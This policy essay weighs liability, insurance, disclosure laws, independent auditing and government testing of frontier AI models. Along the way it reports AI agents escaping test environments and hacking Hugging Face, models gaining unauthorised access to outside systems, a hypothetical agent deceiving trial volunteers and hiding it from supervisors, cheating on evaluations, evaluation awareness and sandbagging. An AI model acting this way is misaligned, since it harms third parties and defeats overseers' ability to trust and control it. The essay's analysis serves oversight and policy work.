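None of this solves the problem of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money earlier, when a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The court would then add punitive damages (a payment beyond compensation) for the risk the developer took.

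In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

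This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, since a rich developer can pay $2 billion but not $1 trillion. Weil acknowledges that it faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that the multiple should rarely go beyond single digits. The multiple in the clinical trial is 200. If it were nine, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion that Weil's method gives.

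Even the full $2 billion may be too little, because the developer pays it only if the small accident happens and leads to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that is 10%, the developer's expected payment is $200 million, but the expected loss it has imposed on everyone else is $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to match that loss, or $200 billion if the chance were 1%, which might bankrupt the company after all. Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly if warning shots are unlikely. It would also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents did nothing to prevent large ones. For instance, a developer could train a model to avoid minor deceptions that people tend to catch, without learning how it would behave with more at stake.

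A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, and before seeing how the model fails. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a regulator can test many models and revise its estimate, while a jury sees one accident and hears from experts paid by each side.

### Insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to buy liability insurance, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. Developers would then pay for risk when they deployed a model, instead of years later. A company that was too optimistic about its model could not deploy it unless it convinced a more cautious insurer or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation, and it would in effect give insurers the job of approving models for release.

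Insurers may be poor gatekeepers for AI developers. They price car insurance using millions of past claims, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap what they will pay, so the largest losses would remain uninsured. They add that some researchers think insurers monitor their customers less closely than people claim, and that in 2024 there was no public record of how much liability insurance, if any, frontier developers had.

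A government could take over the risk above the cap. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators buy insurance and limited their liability beyond it. Weil opposes copying the law for AI because the limit removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Weil thinks the United States could accept that for nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe. No regulator can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI model safe.

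Compulsory insurance therefore seems most useful for medium-sized losses, large enough to ruin a start-up but small enough for an insurer to cover. It would at least ensure that victims of these losses receive compensation.

### Fines for failing to disclose

US state legislatures have mostly chosen a different ex post tool. They require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and fine them if they don't. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three state laws of this kind, in California, New York and Illinois.

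California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly report the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services (O'Melveny). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

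New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published in July 2026. Under the California law, officials mostly have to rely on the developer's account or a whistleblower to learn that a company has ignored its own framework, whereas an auditor could find this out routinely.

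A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, so even the smallest company above the threshold brings in enough revenue to cover it in about 18 hours. A company with revenue of $20 billion does so in less than half an hour. The expected fine is only $100,000 if officials detect one breach in ten. If a company's framework promises a test that would delay a launch by a week, the fine alone is very unlikely to persuade the company to wait.

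*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53's penalties and enforcement powers after the technology industry lobbied them. But a developer that breaches the law can face more than a fine. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignored its own framework would be in a worse position if someone later sued over an injury. The law also makes companies document risks that they might prefer not to write down.

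Defenders of SB 53 see its main purpose as producing information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to check what the companies say about those practices. On this view, the size of the fine matters less than whether the state finds out about serious problems. The law's first year was not encouraging in this respect.

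### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI said that it was complying with the law and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The dispute exposes a weakness in fining companies for breaking their own promises, since a violation is hard to prove when the promise is vague.

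A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped onto the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint California later filed. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar escape as an example of conduct for which a developer might be liable, but it involved a computer worm rather than AI agents. In their example, researchers prompt a model to write the worm, which then escapes from the company's test environment and damages computers elsewhere.

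SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The law's list of critical incidents mainly covers events that involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. It also includes some dangerous deception by a model, except in tests designed to provoke it. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom the company had given access on its own terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee holding the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

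California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state also claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026,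 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court might instead count each customer whom OpenAI misled, and a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much care to take, because its size depends almost entirely on a counting method that OpenAI could not have known when it ran the test.

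The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order changing how the company works. The order may matter most, because it could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its future tests properly. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so an ordinary claim for compensation would probably be small, however dangerous the episode was. With such an order, a judge would be setting safety rules for frontier AI development, but only for one company and only after its agents had attacked someone.

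## Why not rely on developers' own tests?

California can fine a company for failing to publish its risk assessment, but the company designs the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. Self-assessment costs the state little, and the people doing it know the model well. But they have a conflict of interest, because their findings could delay their own employer's product.

### The case against self-assessment

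A developer usually earns money from a model only after releasing it. This incentive can distort test results even if the testers don't lie, because they can stop testing too early. Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and further training. A team that stops after one week may honestly report that a model can't do something it would have done in the third week.

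Outsiders have found problems that developers missed. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is evidence of blind spots rather than dishonesty, since Anthropic had given METR access. California has alleged that OpenAI did not disclose most of its testing incidents, which would be a failure of candour, but no court has ruled on the allegation yet.

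Competition also shortens testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had previously taken months. Suppose two rivals would each spend four more weeks on tests if the other did the same. If neither trusts the other to wait, both launch early, with less testing than they wanted. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem, which one company's good intentions cannot. Leading developers seem to accept that competition has this effect. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed publicly that the industry needed to slow down to ensure adequate oversight and safety, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*.

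Each company chooses the level of danger at which it will hold a model back, and can later change it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Promises about outside testing are also loose. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Some flexibility is sensible, because a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing. But a company that relaxes a threshold just as its model approaches it should have to convince someone outside the company that the change is justified.

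Companies run different safety tests and publish the results at different times, so outsiders struggle to compare them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said that many evaluations ignore how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses to prompts vary (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

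Outside testing doesn't automatically fix this. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. But a single body that ran the same tests on every model would probably make similar mistakes each time, so its ranking of the models could be useful even if the scores were unreliable.

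Companies also know less than governments about some threats. A developer can hire biologists and read published research, but it probably doesn't know which step of a weapons programme a particular hostile group has failed to complete. A model that helps with that step could be much more dangerous than its average score suggests. Intelligence agencies may know which step it is, but they can't put it in a public test. It is hard to judge how often this matters, because the best evidence would be secret. The argument also applies only to subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, where officials have classified knowledge, and not to harms such as a chatbot giving teenagers bad advice.

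### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside firm may not help much if the company chooses and pays it. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards: an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about $480 per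 audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
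- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that 59% did.

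| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported as within the limit, compared with re-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

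About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The average is also affected by a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

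An honest report was riskiest for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

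### Evaluator shopping

An AI company that can choose its evaluator may look for the least demanding and most generous one. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping". Evaluator shopping can do harm even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model poses a danger that each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing. A company that has to accept one evaluator chosen at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can commission three reports and publish only the best, the chance rises to about 66%, and with five reports to about 83%. Making the company publish every report would remove much of this advantage, but it could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

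Private evaluators have proposed some protections. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators working inside a company should accept no payment that depends on their findings. This rule would have dealt with only part of the problem in Gujarat, where auditors could also win future work by building a reputation for leniency. For AI evaluators, future access may matter as much as future fees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries about losing both a job offer from the company and an invitation to return if he writes a critical report. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's independence standard can't remove that pressure.

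Gujarat's solution was to stop plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. A government could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, and Anthropic's framework suggests both. But the experiment compared two forms of outside audit and included no self-audits or audits by government staff, so it provides no direct evidence that officials would do better than private firms.

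The comparison with AI is also weak because pollution has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement. Two competent auditors at the same chimney should therefore get similar readings, whereas two competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree. A re-check would still catch one important mistake, because if a second team gets a model to complete a task that the first team said it couldn't do, the first team was wrong. But two failures wouldn't prove that the model can't do the task, because a third team might succeed.

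Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms with similar skills. There are far fewer frontier AI evaluators, and a random draw might send cybersecurity specialists to judge a biological risk. Evaluators would also depend on the developer for access to the model, its logs and its staff, whereas a factory can't easily hide its chimney from an auditor. The Gujarat regulator was also willing to punish bad results. If AI developers face no penalty for bad results, better testers may produce more honest reports without making the models safer.

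### What developers do better

Developers know their models best. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise in AI, and an August 2026 Fortune commentary that supported outside verification acknowledged that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. Developers also have the computing power to run very large tests. They can examine a model throughout training and change course when they find a problem, whereas outsiders have mostly tested particular versions through an external interface.

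During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the visiting staff could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A government team with the same access would have had the same problems.

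Outside testing may also make developers less careful, since a company that expects officials to find the dangers may spend less on looking for them. This is a good reason to keep self-assessment compulsory, but not to rely on it alone. An outside evaluator can examine the company's own results and concentrate on the gaps, which is much cheaper than repeating every test.

Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own safety staff. They want these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would gain some of the developer's knowledge, but they might also come to see the company's problems from its point of view.

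### Government testers or private ones?

Private evaluators have many ties to the companies they examine. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping staff and charitable funders among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. These ties make the evaluators' findings easier for critics to dismiss, though they don't show that the findings were wrong.

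Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who can audit frontier AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold shares in these companies. It recommends that lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. Where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, it suggests letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

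A public body doesn't need the company's fees, but it may still lack independence. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press. Since companies can withdraw from its voluntary agreements at any time, CAISI has the same reason as a private evaluator to avoid offending them. Officials also answer to politicians, who may want a national champion to succeed or a disfavoured company to fail.

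Governments may find it harder to hire skilled staff, because developers can offer shares as well as higher salaries. Private evaluators have the same difficulty, and the Council on Foreign Relations article describes companies hiring away their staff. The think tank Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic assessments. The British government has allocated more to AISI, £400 million up to the end of the decade according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

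Private evaluation costs the taxpayer less but needs another source of funding. A common fund financed by the developers would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company. Insurers could also contribute, since an insurer that would have to cover the losses has a good reason to want an accurate report. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an auditing institute, told Fortune in January 2026 that a specialist AI insurer had donated to the institute.

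Governments have a clear advantage in handling secrets. Officials with security clearances can use classified information about threats, and they can examine several rival companies without working for any of them. But governments may tell the public very little, as with the White House's voluntary testing framework. Private evaluators can publish more if their contracts allow it.

Perhaps the most serious objection to regulator-run evaluation is that regulatory powers would destroy companies' trust in the evaluator. The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should remain a technical body because becoming a regulator would undermine its trusted position and its productive relationship with industry. Companies let AISI see unreleased models partly because it can't fine them or stop a launch. If it could, their lawyers might limit every answer to what the law required, and engineers would stop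 mentioning problems informally.

This is a real drawback, but the argument is weaker than it seems, because a regulator with a legal right of access depends less on goodwill, and voluntary access is least dependable when a company has something to hide. The Institute also wanted AISI to share relevant information with regulators that could hold developers to account. Companies that expected this would have reason to be guarded with AISI even if it had no powers of its own. Separating the testers from the officials who impose penalties may preserve some trust, but probably not all of it.

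A regulator that has powers may not use them well, either. Gujarat's courts introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed, but the regulator only skimmed the audit reports because it didn't believe them. Assigning the private auditors at random and re-checking their work made them much more useful. A government might get more from supervising private AI evaluators this way than from running a small testing team of its own.

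### Who chooses the outside tester?

By 2026 the largest developers were themselves asking for outside checks. Anthropic wrote in its June framework that "self-assessment is not enough". OpenAI's plan, published the same month, would make a strengthened CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In September the chief executives of both companies promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

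Developers may influence who checks their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that both companies were developing their own audit systems and selecting the evaluators. Under OpenAI's plan, each developer would hire its own auditor. Fathom advocates private verification, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls this arrangement weaker than a system of government-licensed evaluators with rules on financial independence.

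Anthropic's first choices have also drawn criticism. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, a post by the pseudonymous writer claudenews (2026), describes Anthropic's decision to pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy that is also its customer and business partner. If the account is accurate, the arrangement appears to breach the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

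Control over publication may matter as much as the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry valuable ideas to a competitor, but the information a company most wants to protect can also be what the public needs to judge a model's risk.

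One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for private evaluators to compare the companies' safety practices.

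## How does a government test a model, and can the result be trusted?

Independent testing is only useful if the tests work, and two government centres have now run enough of them to give some idea of how well they do. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five US developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first trends report. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the first counts evaluations, each of which may cover only one danger, and the second counts systems.

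### From access to decision

An evaluation starts with an agreement about access, and its terms limit what the testers can learn. For example, METR, a private organisation, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It could use the model for 10 business days through an API, which let it send requests to the model on the company's servers, and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). But it relied mainly on material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Government testers have their own agreements, but they also depend on the developer's cooperation as long as testing is voluntary.

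The testers then need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which developers often give CAISI. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI can switch off developers' misuse filters because developers treat it as a trusted partner.

Next, the testers choose a threat and turn it into a task that a model can pass or fail. "Could this model help hackers?" is too vague to test. OpenAI's policy on severe risks has a more definite threshold. It classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The capability is also "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The testers still have to decide what counts as well defended.

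Elicitation comes next, and seemingly minor choices can change the result. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast frontier models appear to be improving. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may cut off this year's model halfway through a task. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a tool that keeps a test running until the estimate is stable.

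Testers also need a baseline to interpret a score. They can compare the model with people working without it, with its predecessor, or with models that anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If open models are about six months behind, a government that blocks the release of a closed model may delay wide access to its capabilities by about six months, but probably not by much more.

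The testers then report to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 review, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement, but readers can't tell what changed.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, unless an authority has a veto.

### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into, and this one imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The designers had planted a route through it. AISI then wanted to know whether a model could break into a better defended network with no planted route.

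The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, with these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
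|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50 and involved no human help. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold.

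Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI used only one. GPT-6 Astra's score also leaves out runs that did not finish, which would make the score too high if the model's worst runs were the least likely to finish.

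The test conditions further limit what the result shows. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the figures describe what the models could do for someone who had removed or defeated the safeguards, not for an ordinary customer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run and disconnect the affected machines.

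A setup error also gave the models a head start. This is the most awkward limitation because Zero Energy was meant to have no easy way in. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure suggests that the error doesn't fully explain the results, but AISI would need to repeat the test without the error to be sure.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model later that month and assigned the "Critical" rating itself. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. If the UK required government approval before release, officials would have had only a few days after the test to decide whether the model's safeguards were strong enough.

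### A failed attempt does not prove inability

The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a model's failure can mislead. In September 2026 the private evaluator Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Less than three months later, AISI reported that the model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, since "hardened" can mean many things and AISI's network had the setup error. But a regulator that took the September result as proof that GPT-6 Astra couldn't attack a well-defended network would probably have been wrong.

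Short tests can also hide large differences between models. On Irregular's individual exercises in attacking networks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, but on Zero Energy the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. One possible reason is that errors accumulate over a long task. If an attack has 32 steps and failing any one of them ends it, a model that gets each step right 94% of the time completes the attack only about 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 72% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can recover from some mistakes.

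Testers also run most tests only a few times. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and the testers may conclude that the model can't do it. A criminal who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, many criminal groups could afford that.

Small samples make it hard to compare versions, too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If both versions had a 45% chance of success, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved a second range, an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

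Successes can also mislead, because a model that finds an unintended shortcut may get credit for a skill it never used. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to check how the model reached its answer, which takes time when a single run lasts for days.

This uncertainty affects *s*, which in the approval-gate formula is the share of dangerous models that a test detects. Measuring *s* directly seems very difficult because it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. But testers can estimate part of *s* by hiding a known capability in a model and asking another team to find it.

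### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a separate problem. Alignment evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives its user when that would help it finish a task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

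Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their trials. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic trains its models to act the same way whether or not they think someone is observing them.

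Anthropic has tried to measure when awareness affects a model's choices. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. This figure can be much lower than 96% because it counts only cases in which awareness affected a choice, and it comes from different tests.

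cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how these choices changed. This seems right. If awareness made the model slightly more polite, the alignment results are still useful. If it stopped the model from doing something dangerous, they are not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, doing things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

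This problem affects capability tests less, because a model that recognises a hacking exercise can still try its best. The exception is sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. A sandbagging model can look harmless, but no model can break into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 without the ability to do so. A model's awareness of being tested is therefore another reason to give more weight to a success than to a failure.

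### Changes after release

Even an accurate test can go out of date, because a model's capabilities depend partly on the prompts and tools people use with it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Further training can change those capabilities more. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering removed dangerous abilities without much harm to useful ones, but the effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. A government could therefore correctly find that such a model lacked a dangerous ability and still be wrong about what people could do with it a month later.

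When a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can anticipate large changes to it, and a regulator could require notice of them. Once a model can be downloaded, others can train it further, so testers have to do such training themselves before release to find out what others might achieve. This is a form of elicitation, and a determined outsider may put more effort into it than a government team that has other models to test.

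### Risks inside the company

Testing just before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use and testing, as the Hugging Face attack did. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but published them on 9 November, so the model existed for at least six weeks before the public could read an outside view of it.

Anthropic argues in its own risk report that a model with flawed values would be less likely to cause a catastrophe through use by outside customers than through use inside the company. Internal agents can have access to the company's code, computers and next models. If Anthropic is right, an approval requirement at public release comes at the wrong stage for this risk. It would still work against misuse by criminals and terrorists, who mostly can't use a model until it is released or stolen.

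Developers have started to check models before their own staff use them. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model, and Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment. These checks happen at the right time, but they are self-assessments.

A government could ask to test every model before internal use, but testing through an API would miss much of the danger. The danger depends on what the company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them, as well as on what the model can do. A well-behaved model with access to everything could be riskier than a less reliable one in a sealed environment. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testers who only send requests to a model can't examine the company's permissions and monitoring.

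### When a test causes an incident

Testers want to see the most a model can do, so they remove safeguards and provide realistic tools. In July 2026 this went wrong at AISI, which had given several models a hacking exercise with open internet access and the misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and published an account the following week.

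AISI accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests, and found the problem through general security checks. The four incidents Anthropic described happened in tests built by a private evaluation partner, so the danger isn't limited to government testing.

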